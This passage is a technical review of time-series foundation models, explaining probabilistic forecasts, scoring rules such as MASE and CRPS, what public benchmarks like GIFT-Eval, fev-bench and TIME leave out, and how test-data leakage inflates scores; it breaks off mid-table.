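# Evaluating time-series foundation models beyond point accuracy: calibration, distribution shift and tail behaviour in specific domains

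## Time-series foundation models and the forecasts they produce

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at successive times, such as a city's hourly electricity demand or a patient's heart rate each second. Forecasting means estimating the next values from the ones already observed. For most of the field's history, forecasters fitted a separate model to each series or collection of related series. Developers train a time-series foundation model (TSFM) once on a large mixed collection of series, and users then apply it to series from any field without training it further. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), Google's announcement of its newest model, lists retail, finance, manufacturing and healthcare among the fields that have adopted such models.

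Public rankings compare time-series foundation models mostly by average error. People who run a power grid or a hospital ward on these forecasts also need to know things that average error does not show, such as whether outcomes given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten, whether the forecasts stay reliable after conditions change, and how they perform at rare extremes. These questions concern the whole distribution that a model predicts, so it helps to begin with what a forecast contains.

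### What a forecast contains

Suppose that at midnight a grid operator wants to forecast demand for each of the next 24 hours from three weeks of hourly readings. Those 504 readings form the *context window*, the history given to the model. The next 24 hours are the *forecast horizon*, and each hour is a *forecast step*. Many models also accept *covariates*, other series that help predict the target, which here is demand. Past covariates, such as measured wind output, are available only up to midnight, while known-future covariates, such as a holiday calendar, also cover the horizon.

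A *point forecast* gives one number per time step, such as demand of 1,000 megawatts at 18:00, while a *probabilistic forecast* gives a distribution over possible values. If $F(y)$ is the model's probability that the outcome is at most $y$, the *predictive quantile* at level $\tau$ is $F^{-1}(\tau)$, the value that the outcome has probability $\tau$ of not exceeding. For example, a 0.9 quantile of 1,150 megawatts means that the model assigns a 90% probability to demand of at most 1,150 megawatts. Two quantiles bound a *prediction interval*. The interval from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile, for instance, should contain the outcome 80% of the time. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that actually fall within an interval. The 0.5 quantile is the median, which most TSFMs use as their point forecast.

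An operator who holds enough generation each hour to meet the 0.9 quantile of forecast demand expects to fall short one hour in ten. The actual rate of shortfalls could be one hour in five even if the median forecast is excellent and the average error is low.

### Fitted models and pretrained models

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) divides the older methods into local and global ones. A local model has separate parameters for each series. One example is ARIMA, which predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors. Global models, such as the neural network N-BEATS, share one set of parameters across all the series in a dataset. Both kinds need training data from the source they forecast. A TSFM uses the same parameters for any series the user supplies. Its output is a *zero-shot forecast* if the model has not been trained or fine-tuned on the dataset that the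 series comes from.

An ARIMA model sets the width of its intervals from its own errors on the series being forecast. A TSFM has no such errors for a new series, only the context window and any covariates, and it estimates the spread of plausible futures using patterns learned from the other series in its training collection. Users can only find out by testing whether that spread suits, for example, hourly demand in one region.

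Most TSFMs use an architecture borrowed from language models. TimesFM-3, a typical example, rescales each input series, cuts it into patches of 32 consecutive time steps and turns each patch into a vector, the counterpart of a word fragment in a language model. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, then combines information across patches and across series, and a last layer, the output head, converts the result into forecasts. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares TimesFM-3 with classical methods, the model's training data contain more than a trillion time points from public datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google search queries and synthetic series. TiRex-2 instead uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory of fixed size forward through the series. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) report in *TiRex-2* that the model can therefore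 process each new patch with the same amount of computation, however long the history grows.

New versions arrive every few months. The table lists the main recent families. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | Quantile levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Google | August 2026 | 330 million | 9, from 0.1 to 0.9 |
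| t0-alpha / t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | September 2026 | 102 / 256 million | 5, from 0.1 to 0.9 / 21, from 0.01 to 0.99 |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI and JKU Linz | July 2026 | 82.5 million | evenly spaced grid |
| Toto 2.0 | Datadog | June 2026 | 4 million to 2.5 billion | 9, from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | October 2025 | 120 million | 21, from 0.01 to 0.99 |

Current comparisons also include Salesforce's much smaller Moirai 2.0, with 11.4 million parameters, and Timer-3.5. In one of these comparisons, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), TimesFM-3 had the lowest errors in at least five of eight categories in every test suite.

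### Four ways to represent uncertainty

Every output head has to turn a vector into a distribution. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts TSFMs into four groups by what the head produces. The form of that output determines which questions a user can answer from the forecast.

Moirai 1.x and Toto 1.0 produce a *parametric density*. For each forecast step, the model outputs the parameters of a formula, such as the centre, width and tail weight of a Student-t distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one), or of a weighted mixture of such curves. Training maximises the probability that the formula assigns to the actual outcomes. In principle, such a model can report the probability of crossing any threshold and a quantile at any level, even 0.999. But the formula determines the shape of the distribution, especially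 in the far tail, where there are few data to constrain the fit. According to *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), Toto 1.0 draws 256 samples from its density and reads the quantiles off those. Its 0.99 quantile therefore depends on the two or three largest samples, which further reduces the advantage of having a full density. Datadog dropped the approach in the next version because the Student-t mixture became numerically unstable as the models grew and diverged when predictions approached zero (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026, *Toto 2.0*).

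Chronos-T5 and TabPFN-TS use a *discretised distribution*. They divide the range of values into bins and output a probability for each bin, much as a language model outputs a probability for each possible next word. Adding up the probabilities from the lowest bin upward gives $F$. Bins can represent almost any shape, including two separate peaks for a machine that is either on or off. However, they cannot capture detail finer than the width of a bin, and Chronos-T5 cannot assign any probability to values beyond the outermost bins.

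*Direct quantile* models skip the density and output $F^{-1}(\tau)$ at a fixed list of levels. They include Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3, TiRex, Moirai 2.0, Toto 2.0 and t0. No formula constrains the forecast's shape, but the forecast exists only at the chosen levels. There are five levels in t0-alpha, nine in TimesFM-3, 21 in Chronos-2 and 99 in *TS-ICL* (2026). A user can interpolate between two levels but not beyond the last one, and the software packages for TiRex and t0-alpha return the 0.9 quantile when asked for the 0.99 quantile. Chronos-2 learns the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles directly. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the earlier report, justifies this by the need to cover rare events. Separately estimated quantiles can also cross, with the 0.8 quantile above the 0.9 quantile. Toto 2.0 sorts them afterwards, while t0-alpha builds each level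 by adding a positive amount to the one below.

Quantile models also give no information about how forecast steps move together, which may be a more serious gap for safety-relevant uses. Each quantile describes only one step. If the 0.9 quantile of a 24-hour forecast equals a line's capacity in every hour, each hour has a 10% chance of overload. The same forecast is consistent with a 10% chance of at least one overload during the day if the hours rise and fall together, and a 92% chance if they are independent ($1 - 0.9^{24}$).

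Forecasters can answer that kind of question with *sampled trajectories*. Sundial uses flow matching to learn to turn random noise into future paths, and each run produces one path over the whole horizon. A user can estimate the chance of an overload during the day from the share of paths that contain one. The same paths also give quantiles for a single step, where each quantile is the value below which a given share of the paths lies. The number of paths limits the precision of these estimates. A hundred paths are too few to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand event from an impossible one. Toto 1.0 and Chronos-T5 also produce paths when they generate a forecast piece by piece from random draws.

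Meyer and colleagues see the field converging on quantiles, which are simpler and require less computation because they need no sampling. As a result, versions of the same model can produce different types of forecast. Toto and Moirai both switched from densities to quantiles in version 2.0, and Chronos switched from bins to quantiles with an intermediate version, Chronos-Bolt. Findings about the calibration of Toto 1.0 are therefore of rather little use to users of Toto 2.0. Tests also lag behind releases. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* covers 14 models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 but not TimesFM-3 or Toto 2.0.

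### Horizons longer than one pass

One run of the network, called a forward pass, produces a limited number of future steps. The traditional way to forecast further is autoregression, which appends the forecast to the context window as if it were data and runs the model again. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of autoregression, using the example of a 256-step forecast from a model that outputs 64 steps per pass.

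The point method, which Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.0 use, appends only the median or the mean forecast to the input. The second pass therefore treats the 64 forecast values as observations, and the intervals from step 65 onwards do not carry over the uncertainty that had built up by step 64.

Moirai 2.0 extends its forecasts by branching. After the first pass, the software makes one copy of the context window for each quantile level and extends each copy with the forecasts at that level, so one copy continues from the 0.1 quantiles and another from the 0.9 quantiles. With nine levels, the nine copies each produce nine quantiles for the next steps. The software pools these 81 values at each step, takes nine quantiles of the pool, and repeats the process. This preserves some of the uncertainty, but a copy that stays at the 0.9 quantile for 64 steps in a row is an unlikely path for a series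 whose shocks fade quickly.

The trajectory method, which Toto 1.0 uses, extends each copy of the context window with one random draw per step from the predicted distribution. Adler and colleagues ran 100 such copies and took the final quantiles across them at each step. They found this better calibrated than branching, but it needs about 300 passes for the 256 steps, compared with 28 for branching with nine levels and four for the point method.

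Recent models mostly avoid the problem up to a certain horizon. TiRex was trained with blocks of patches blanked out, and at forecasting time the whole horizon enters as one more block of missing values, which the model fills in. The review *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits this design with preventing the error build-up that comes from feeding forecasts back. TimesFM-3, Toto 2.0 and t0 have adopted the same training scheme. Khwaja and colleagues found single-pass forecasts generally stable up to about 768 steps on synthetic signals, and for longer horizons Toto 2.0 can work in blocks and feed the median back. Chronos-2 and t0-alpha produce up to 1,024 steps at once and then use a form of branching. In a 3,072-step test by Meyer and colleagues, the choice of strategy changed t0-alpha's accuracy by only a few percent, much less than fresh observations did.

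### How to score a forecast

Error in megawatts means little next to error in heartbeats, so benchmarks divide by the error of a simple reference. The usual reference is the *seasonal naive forecast*, which repeats the value from one season earlier. With season length $m$ (24 for hourly data with a daily rhythm) it is

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m} \quad \text{for } h \le m,$$

and for longer horizons it keeps repeating the last season. With $m = 1$ it becomes the plain naive forecast, "same as the last value".

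The *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) divides the average error of the point forecast by $d$, the average error that the seasonal naive forecast made on the past data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{H\,d}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big|\hat y_{T+h} - y_{T+h}\big|, \qquad d = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=1}^{T-m} \big|y_{t+m} - y_t\big|.$$

Here is a toy series with a season of four steps, two seasons of history and one season to forecast.

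| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First past season | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Second past season | 22 | 32 | 38 | 32 |
| Predicted median | 23 | 33 | 40 | 31 |
| Predicted 0.9 quantile | 26 | 34 | 43 | 34 |
| Outcome | 24 | 36 | 39 | 30 |

The medians miss by 1, 3, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. The two past seasons differ by 2 at every step, so the MASE is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The seasonal naive forecast for the new season would have been 22, 32, 38 and 32, with an average error of 2.25 and a MASE of 1.125. Leaderboards often divide the model's MASE by the seasonal naive MASE, which here gives 0.75 / 1.125 = 0.67. Meyer and colleagues list an average of such ratios, 0.6668, for TimesFM-3 on GIFT-Eval, the most widely used public benchmark.

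Definitions of MASE vary, so values from different papers may not be comparable. Adler and colleagues divide the model's error by that of a plain one-step naive forecast over the forecast period. That naive forecast uses each true value to predict the next. On their blood glucose data, every TSFM had a MASE between 5.8 and 6.4.

MASE looks only at the median. For any other quantile, the standard penalty is the *pinball loss*. If $q$ is the predicted quantile at level $\tau$ and $y$ the outcome,

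$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, an outcome above the quantile adds nine times as much loss as one equally far below it. In the toy series, the first outcome lies 2 below its 0.9 quantile, so its loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The second lies 2 above, so its loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The other two each lie 4 below and have a loss of 0.4. The total loss is 2.8, or 0.7 per step.

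The expected value of this lopsided penalty is lowest when $q$ is the true $\tau$-quantile. If $G$ is the true distribution function of the outcome, raising $q$ slightly changes the expected loss at the rate $(1-\tau)\,G(q) - \tau\,(1 - G(q)) = G(q) - \tau$. This rate is zero, and the expected loss is lowest, where the outcome falls below $q$ with probability $\tau$. Direct quantile models train on this loss for the same reason.

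The *weighted quantile loss* (WQL) combines several levels and removes the units. For a set $Q$ of levels, with sums over all series and steps of a dataset,

$$\text{WQL} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\tau \in Q} \frac{2 \sum \rho_\tau(y, q_\tau)}{\sum |y|}.$$

The outcomes in the toy series add up to 129. The 0.9 level contributes 2 × 2.8 / 129 = 0.043. The pinball loss at the median is half the absolute error, so doubling it gives the total absolute error of 6, and the median contributes 6 / 129 = 0.047. The WQL over these two levels is their average, 0.045.

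The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does the same for a whole distribution, without the scaling:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2 \, dz = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y, F^{-1}(\tau)\big)\, d\tau.$$

The first form measures the squared distance between the predicted distribution and a step at the actual outcome. For a point forecast, it reduces to the absolute error. The second form is an average of pinball losses over every level from 0 to 1, which is why benchmarks can approximate CRPS by WQL. The "CRPS" figures that GIFT-Eval publishes are WQL over nine levels, 0.1 to 0.9, divided by the score of the seasonal naive forecast. The sum has no term for levels outside that range, so two models with the same nine quantiles get the same score, even if one model's 0.99 quantile is just above its 0.9 quantile and the other's is ten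 times higher.

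## What public forecasting benchmarks measure and leave out

Developers of time-series foundation models mostly report scores from three public benchmarks: GIFT-Eval (Salesforce, 2024), fev-bench (Amazon, 2025) and TIME (a mostly academic group, 2026). Each has a fixed list of *tasks*. A task pairs a dataset with a forecast horizon, and a model's error on the task is its average error over many forecasts. Salesforce and Amazon have their own models in the comparison, and two of TIME's authors work for Datadog, another developer.

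### Three collections of tasks

*GIFT-EVAL* (Aksu, Woo et al., 2024) collects 23 public datasets from seven fields. Some come in several versions, such as hourly and daily readings of the same quantity, for a total of 55 versions. Every version is tested at a short forecast horizon, and some are also tested at a medium and a long one, usually 10 and 15 times the short one. This gives 97 tasks, 42 of which repeat a version at a longer horizon. The last 10% of each dataset is test data, split into consecutive windows one horizon long.

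Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) avoid such repeats in *fev-bench* because they add little new information. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from 96 datasets, with horizons that suit the application, such as 168 hours for hourly energy demand. Models forecast from up to 20 successive dates in datasets with fewer than ten series, up to ten dates in datasets with ten to 2,000 series, and a single date in larger ones.

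In *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks for reusing the same old public data, which may have been in a model's training set. They gathered 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used and defined 98 tasks on them. They set the horizons, with help from a language model, to suit how people would use each forecast, and chose test periods that cover whole seasonal cycles.

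| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets / tasks | 55 / 97 | 96 / 100 | 50 / 98 |
| Energy datasets | 16 | 26 | 4 |
| Healthcare datasets | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Sampling intervals | 10 seconds to a year | 1 minute to a year | 5 minutes to a quarter |
| Tasks with covariates | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Published aggregates | error ratio, average rank | skill score, win rate | error ratio |

Healthcare is a small part of all three benchmarks. In GIFT-Eval it supplies 1,036 of 144,246 series and less than 0.1% of the observations. Shchur and colleagues exclude data sampled more than once a minute, such as brain-wave recordings, because people typically use them for classification or anomaly detection. None of the three benchmarks contains data comparable to a heart rate measured every second.

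### From errors to rankings

All three benchmarks score the median forecast by MASE. For the rest of the distribution, GIFT-Eval uses the nine-level WQL, which it calls CRPS. TIME also reports a CRPS figure, which its software computes from the quantiles a model outputs. Fev-bench scores the same nine levels as GIFT-Eval by the *scaled quantile loss* (SQL), which divides each series' pinball losses by its past seasonal naive error, the same scaling MASE uses. This changes the result when a dataset mixes large and small series. In electricity data, for example, WQL adds up the losses in megawatts before dividing, so a city counts for far more than a village, while SQL gives both similar weight.

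A benchmark then has to combine about a hundred task errors. Let $E_{rj}$ be the error of model $j$ on task $r$, and $E_{r\beta}$ that of the seasonal naive forecast. The *skill score* over $R$ tasks is

$$S_j = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)^{1/R},$$

which is one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. GIFT-Eval and TIME publish the geometric mean itself. In a geometric mean, half the baseline's error on one task and twice its error on another cancel out. The *win rate* ignores the size of the errors. It is the share of all comparisons with other models, task by task, in which a model has the lower error, with ties counting half. GIFT-Eval's average rank carries the same information, since a model with average rank $\bar r$ among $M$ models has a win rate of $(M - \bar r)/(M - 1)$.

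Suppose a benchmark compares two models with a baseline on ten tasks. Model A's error is 0.8 times the baseline's on nine tasks and twice the baseline's on the tenth. Model B's error is 0.9 times the baseline's on all ten.

| | Model A | Model B | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of ratios | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Skill score | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| Average rank | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
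| Win rate | 90% | 55% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Worst ratio | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Model A leads on every measure the benchmarks publish, but on the tenth task its error is twice that of a forecast that copies the previous season. Its error there would have to reach 7.5 times that of the copied forecast before its skill score fell to zero, and even then its win rate would not change. Model B would be the better choice for a hospital whose data resemble the tenth task.

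A single failure affects the overall score less when there are more tasks. Fev-bench also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating. A model with a ratio of 0.6 on 99 tasks and 100 or more on the last one still has a skill score of 37%, compared with 40% if its ratio were 0.6 on all 100. If a model crashes on a task, fev-bench gives it the seasonal naive score, so a crash lowers the skill score less than a forecast that is worse than seasonal naive.

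When a model's developers report that its training data included a task's dataset, fev-bench replaces the model's score on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. According to Meyer and colleagues, this lowered t0-alpha's skill score from 42.9% to 42.2%.

Ansari and colleagues add *improvability*, the average gap between a model and the best model on each task. It comes closer to showing whether a model is ever far behind, but because it is an average, it can still mask a large gap on a single task. On fev-bench, measured by MASE, Chronos-2's improvability was 4.5%, compared with 10.5% for the next model.

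### The leaders in late 2026

According to Jain and Sen, TimesFM-3 had the best average rank of any pretrained model on all three benchmarks when Google released it on 31 August 2026. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models from the French company Mistral, and its comparison of 15 October puts the largest one first on all six measures, ahead of TimesFM-3. The table gives some of the comparison's scores. Lower is better for the error ratios, and higher is better for the skill scores.

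| Model | GIFT-Eval MASE | GIFT-Eval CRPS | TIME MASE | TIME CRPS | fev-bench MASE skill | fev-bench SQL skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 0.658 | 0.446 | 0.626 | 0.522 | 39.5% | 50.4% |
| t0-gamma | 0.661 | 0.452 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 38.0% | 49.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 0.456 | 0.640 | 0.536 | 37.8% | 49.0% |
| Falcon-2.0 | 0.666 | 0.486 | – | – | – | – |
| Toto 2.0 (2.5B) | 0.696 | 0.476 | 0.642 | 0.539 | 32.5% | 44.4% |
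| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.662 | 0.556 | 35.5% | 47.3% |

Timestral may already have lost its lead on fev-bench. In November, *TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) compared its own new model with 23 other open-weight releases. The new model's win rate was lowest against TimeH2O-v1, second lowest against ci-proto and third lowest against Timestral.

The top scores on GIFT-Eval are close. The median forecasts of Timestral-209M have about 1.4% less error than those of TimesFM-3, a difference that is unlikely to matter to a grid operator. Falcon-2.0 matches TimesFM-3 on MASE, which measures point accuracy, but its CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution, is 7% worse, so the quantiles around its median must be considerably less accurate.

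A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the comparison. IBM Research reported that its PatchTST-FM-r1 led GIFT-Eval "among non-agentic, replicable models without data leakage". TAFSUT is fourth on GIFT-Eval by MASE among open-weight releases, but five releases have lower errors in the wider October comparison. Ansari and colleagues describe Chronos-2 as state of the art in October 2026, based on a comparison with models from 2025 and earlier, but it is well behind newer models in the table.

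### The choice of datasets

Before broad benchmarks existed, researchers tested each model on a handful of datasets they chose themselves. Roque and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the models they compared could appear best on four suitably chosen datasets. There are 3.9 million ways to choose four tasks from a list of 100, so it is not surprising that many models look best on at least one set. A fixed list prevents this selection, which is probably the best argument for broad benchmarks. Another argument is that developers sell these models as general forecasters, and a test in one field cannot check that claim.

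Shchur and colleagues estimated how much a model's lead depends on which tasks their benchmark includes. They resampled its 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated the comparison each time. Among the 2025 models, Chronos-2 kept its lead, while TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to separate. Weighting all fields equally, or all sampling frequencies equally, barely changed the ranking, which suggests that it does not depend on the large number of energy and retail tasks. Resampling uses only tasks already in the benchmark, so it cannot show whether the lead would hold on kinds of data the benchmark lacks.

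Broad benchmarks can also show how much different inputs improve forecasts, which a comparison on one or two datasets could hardly establish. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with time-varying covariates, using them raised Chronos-2's SQL skill score from 40.9% to 47.0%. On the 35 tasks with several targets, forecasting the targets jointly raised the score only from 54.4% to 55.0%.

Model rankings change between benchmarks. Measured by MASE, Toto 2.0 has 3% less error than Chronos-2 on TIME but 5% more on fev-bench. Covariates are a likely reason, since TIME has none and Chronos-2 makes good use of them. Rankings can also change within a benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* sorts results into eight structural categories. In one of these, on GIFT-Eval's medium horizons, Chronos-2 has an error ratio of 0.608 and TimesFM-3 has 0.710. Chronos-2 would therefore be the better choice for that kind of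 data, even though TimesFM-3 is better on average.

Petralia and colleagues also ran their models on IND-Eval, a set of 187 industrial tasks from energy, manufacturing and transport. Timestral-209M again came first, and t0-gamma was again the best model from another developer, which suggests that general rankings also hold in specific fields. The rankings matched less well lower down, where Timestral-28M is behind TimesFM-3 on GIFT-Eval but ahead of it on IND-Eval. A general benchmark seems good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but users still need local data to choose a model from it.

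### The choice of reference forecast

When a benchmark averages error ratios with a geometric mean, changing the reference forecast multiplies every model's score by the same factor, so the order of the models stays the same, apart from the effect of the limits on extreme ratios. However, the choice of reference changes how large each model's gain appears. In one category of *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, extending the line from the first to the last observation gives 0.805 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM-3 has a ratio of 0.598 there, so its error is 40% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast but only about 26% lower than that of the straight line.

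*How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (ChandraMohan, 2026) measured this effect on eight hourly electricity series. It kept the forecasts of Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 fixed and changed only the reference. One reference always repeated the previous week. The other was whichever of four simple rules had the lowest error on a 42-day validation period: repeat the last day, repeat the last week, switch between the two by weekday, or blend them. The series and test periods gave 30 cases for each horizon, and a win counted as clear only if confidence intervals supported it.

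| Forecast | Clear wins over last week | Clear wins over selected rule | Median gain over last week | Median gain over selected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, one day ahead | 23 | 22 | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| Chronos-2, one day ahead | 23 | 24 | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt, one week ahead | 21 | 14 | 17.3% | 11.9% |
| Chronos-2, one week ahead | 18 | 15 | 18.7% | 15.3% |

For day-ahead forecasts, using the better reference roughly halved the apparent gain but left the number of clear wins almost the same. For week-ahead forecasts, it reduced the number of Chronos-Bolt's clear wins by a third. In one district of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, the same Chronos-Bolt forecasts had 41.0% less error than last week's values but only 10.5% less than the selected rule. However, in five of the 30 week-ahead cases, the rule selected on past data did worse in the test period than repeating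 last week's values.

Error ratios can mislead when the reference forecast has almost no error. One Portuguese meter had exactly the same reading as a week earlier in 99.4% of its hours, so repeating last week's readings was almost perfectly accurate, and even a good forecast looked very poor in percentage terms. ChandraMohan's study is small and exploratory, with eight partly related series and one family of models, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the ratio's dependence on the reference follows from the arithmetic and will appear in any dataset.

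Software usually infers the season length from the sampling frequency, so even a standard reference can change unnoticed. Shchur and colleagues point out that an update to pandas, a common data library, can change the inferred season length and therefore the MASE.

### What an average score leaves out

For safety-relevant uses, the most important omission is a separate measure of calibration. Quantile loss can fall because intervals become narrower without losing accuracy or because their coverage moves closer to the stated probability, and the published score does not show which happened. Some of the data needed to find out already exist. According to the *It's TIME* code repository (2026), developers who submit a model to TIME upload its predicted quantiles for every test window, so anyone could compute coverage from those files without rerunning the models.

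Average scores also hide how a model performs in particular regimes. Suppose a fev-bench task on hourly demand has 20 one-week test windows, and a heat wave fills one of them. If a model's error triples in that week and is otherwise constant, its average error on the task rises by 10%, and its geometric mean over 100 tasks rises by 0.1%. In some datasets, the test data may not include the difficult period. For example, the last 10% of a two-year series is about ten weeks, which may not include a summer. TIME groups its results by the pattern of each series, such as strong trend or seasonality, but each label covers a whole series, so the grouping doesn't separate a heat wave from the ordinary weeks around it.

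Rare extremes have little influence on scores that stop at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, and data cleaning can remove the extremes themselves. TIME's screening software compares each value with the median of the surrounding readings. If the two differ by more than nine times the interquartile range (the distance between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles), the software replaces the value with the preceding valid reading. Qiao and colleagues chose a wide limit to keep genuine spikes. For electricity demand with a local median of 1,000 megawatts and an interquartile range of 100, the limits would be 100 and 1,900 megawatts. A short blackout that took demand to zero would count as an error, and the cleaned data would show normal demand.

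The cleaning leaves ordinary spikes in the data, but a model can miss them and still score well. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that has a MASE of 0.662 but does not reproduce the sharp spikes that characterise the series.

The benchmarks also penalize forecasts that are too high and too low equally, because the nine quantile levels are symmetric around the median. For a grid operator, a shortage of 100 megawatts can mean cutting off customers, while a surplus of the same size mostly wastes fuel. A model that tends to forecast demand too low could therefore score better than another model and still cost the operator more.

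Finally, all three benchmarks use data on a regular time grid. TIME accepts only series with a regular sampling frequency and drops those with too many gaps. Hospital data are often irregular. A laboratory may analyse a patient's blood at 08:10 and 08:50 and then not again until the evening. To fit these results to an hourly grid, someone has to merge the first two and either leave the following hours empty or fill them with invented values. This loses the exact times and the fact that staff wanted two tests within 40 minutes, which may itself be a sign that the patient was unwell. *Towards Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on Native Scientific Data* (ODonnell, Kolbeinsson and colleagues) found that such preprocessing makes forecasts considerably worse, by an amount that depends on the model's architecture. Conventional benchmarks cannot measure this effect because they give every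 model data that are already aligned. The paper proposes a benchmark with data from nuclear fusion, healthcare and climate science that keeps the original timestamps.

### Judging a claim

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman (2026) advises organisations considering these models to check first which statistical methods the developers used for comparison, how they tuned them, and whether they combined several, as the studies that established these methods did. His main evidence that developers neglect this is a 2024 critique, which is older than any model in the table of leaders. Fev-bench does include a combination of statistical methods. That combination has an SQL skill score of 20.7%, compared with 38.9% for Chronos-Bolt, so weak baselines probably do not explain the whole advantage of pretrained models.

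Hyndman also advises weighing total cost and describes statistical methods as cheap and fast. But on fev-bench, the statistical combination took a median of 147 seconds per 100 series, while Chronos-2 took 0.8 seconds on a mid-range GPU. Computing time is therefore no longer a general argument against foundation models, although hosting one still costs money and its forecasts are still hard to explain.

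Hyndman also recommends testing on one's own data with a rolling-origin backtest, which repeats the forecast from many past dates and gives the model only what was known on each date. This is the most useful advice for grid operators and hospitals, because they can choose dates that include heat waves or epidemics, score the quantiles that matter to them and keep the missing values in their data. Backtesting does not entirely solve the problem of models having seen the test data, because even private records can resemble public series from the same period if events such as the COVID-19 pandemic affected both.

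## Whether the benchmark data were new to the model

Benchmarks report zero-shot scores, but the test data are often not new to the model, because developers build their training collections largely from the public archives that supply those data. Information about the test data can then reach the model through its training data, which is called *leakage* and makes its scores overstate how well it will forecast the future.

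*Direct leakage* occurs when the training data contain the test series, sometimes under another name or on another scale. *Indirect leakage* occurs when the training data contain other series from the test period that respond to the same events. For example, a model trained on German share prices up to the end of 2020 has been fitted to the pandemic crash. That can help it forecast American share prices for March 2020, even if it was trained on no American series.

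### Test series in the training data

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced which datasets the developers of 22 models had used for training and which for testing. The revised version of February 2026 covers 401 datasets. Only 6% of them, about 24, were not in any of the 22 models' pretraining or fine-tuning data. Someone comparing just two models can choose from more datasets that neither has trained on, but a public leaderboard needs datasets that are new to every model on it.

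Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on the Australian Electricity Demand dataset. Moirai was trained on one part of it and tested on another, while Chronos and TimesFM used it as unseen test data. A subset with every value divided by 1,000 also circulates under the name Elecdemand, so a search for matching names or values would miss the overlap.

The Solar dataset has a more complicated history. Chronos trained on solar power data from all US states, at five-minute and hourly intervals, taken from the original provider. GIFT-Eval tests models on the Alabama part of the same data, which it took from another research group's repository and averaged over longer intervals. Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers trained on another version of the Alabama data, from the Monash archive. The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the connection and left the dataset out of their training data as a precaution. The Sundial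 team reports removing all overlaps with GIFT-Eval but does not list them, so nobody else can check the claim.

The best evidence on how much direct leakage helps comes from an experiment by GIFT-Eval's developers, which Meyer and colleagues reanalysed. The experiment compared the published Moirai, whose training data contained 0.1% of the test data, with a Moirai model whose training data contained none of it. The published model's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 4 percentage points for the small version, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. Six of the 36 pairs of errors behind these averages appear under two different datasets, which must be a copying mistake. Leaving out either copy gives differences of about 5, 14 and 32 points, so the gap still grows with model size. The two training collections also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole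 gap.

### Correlated series from the same period

Rodrigo and Ortiz demonstrated indirect leakage in 2024 with passenger numbers from Madrid. They trained a model on bus, road and train series and used it to forecast the metro, which was not in the training data. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training series stopped at the start of the metro's test period and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued to the end of that period. This is close to a best case for leakage, because nearly all the training series moved together with the metro.

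Meyer and colleagues tested whether the effect persists when correlated series are a small part of the training data. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, seven of them stock indices and the rest unrelated to finance. In one version the indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Both versions then forecast the 2020 values of the S&P 500, a US index absent from the training data. The table gives the average over ten training runs with different random seeds.

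| | Indices end in 2019 | Indices continue through 2020 |
|---|---|---|
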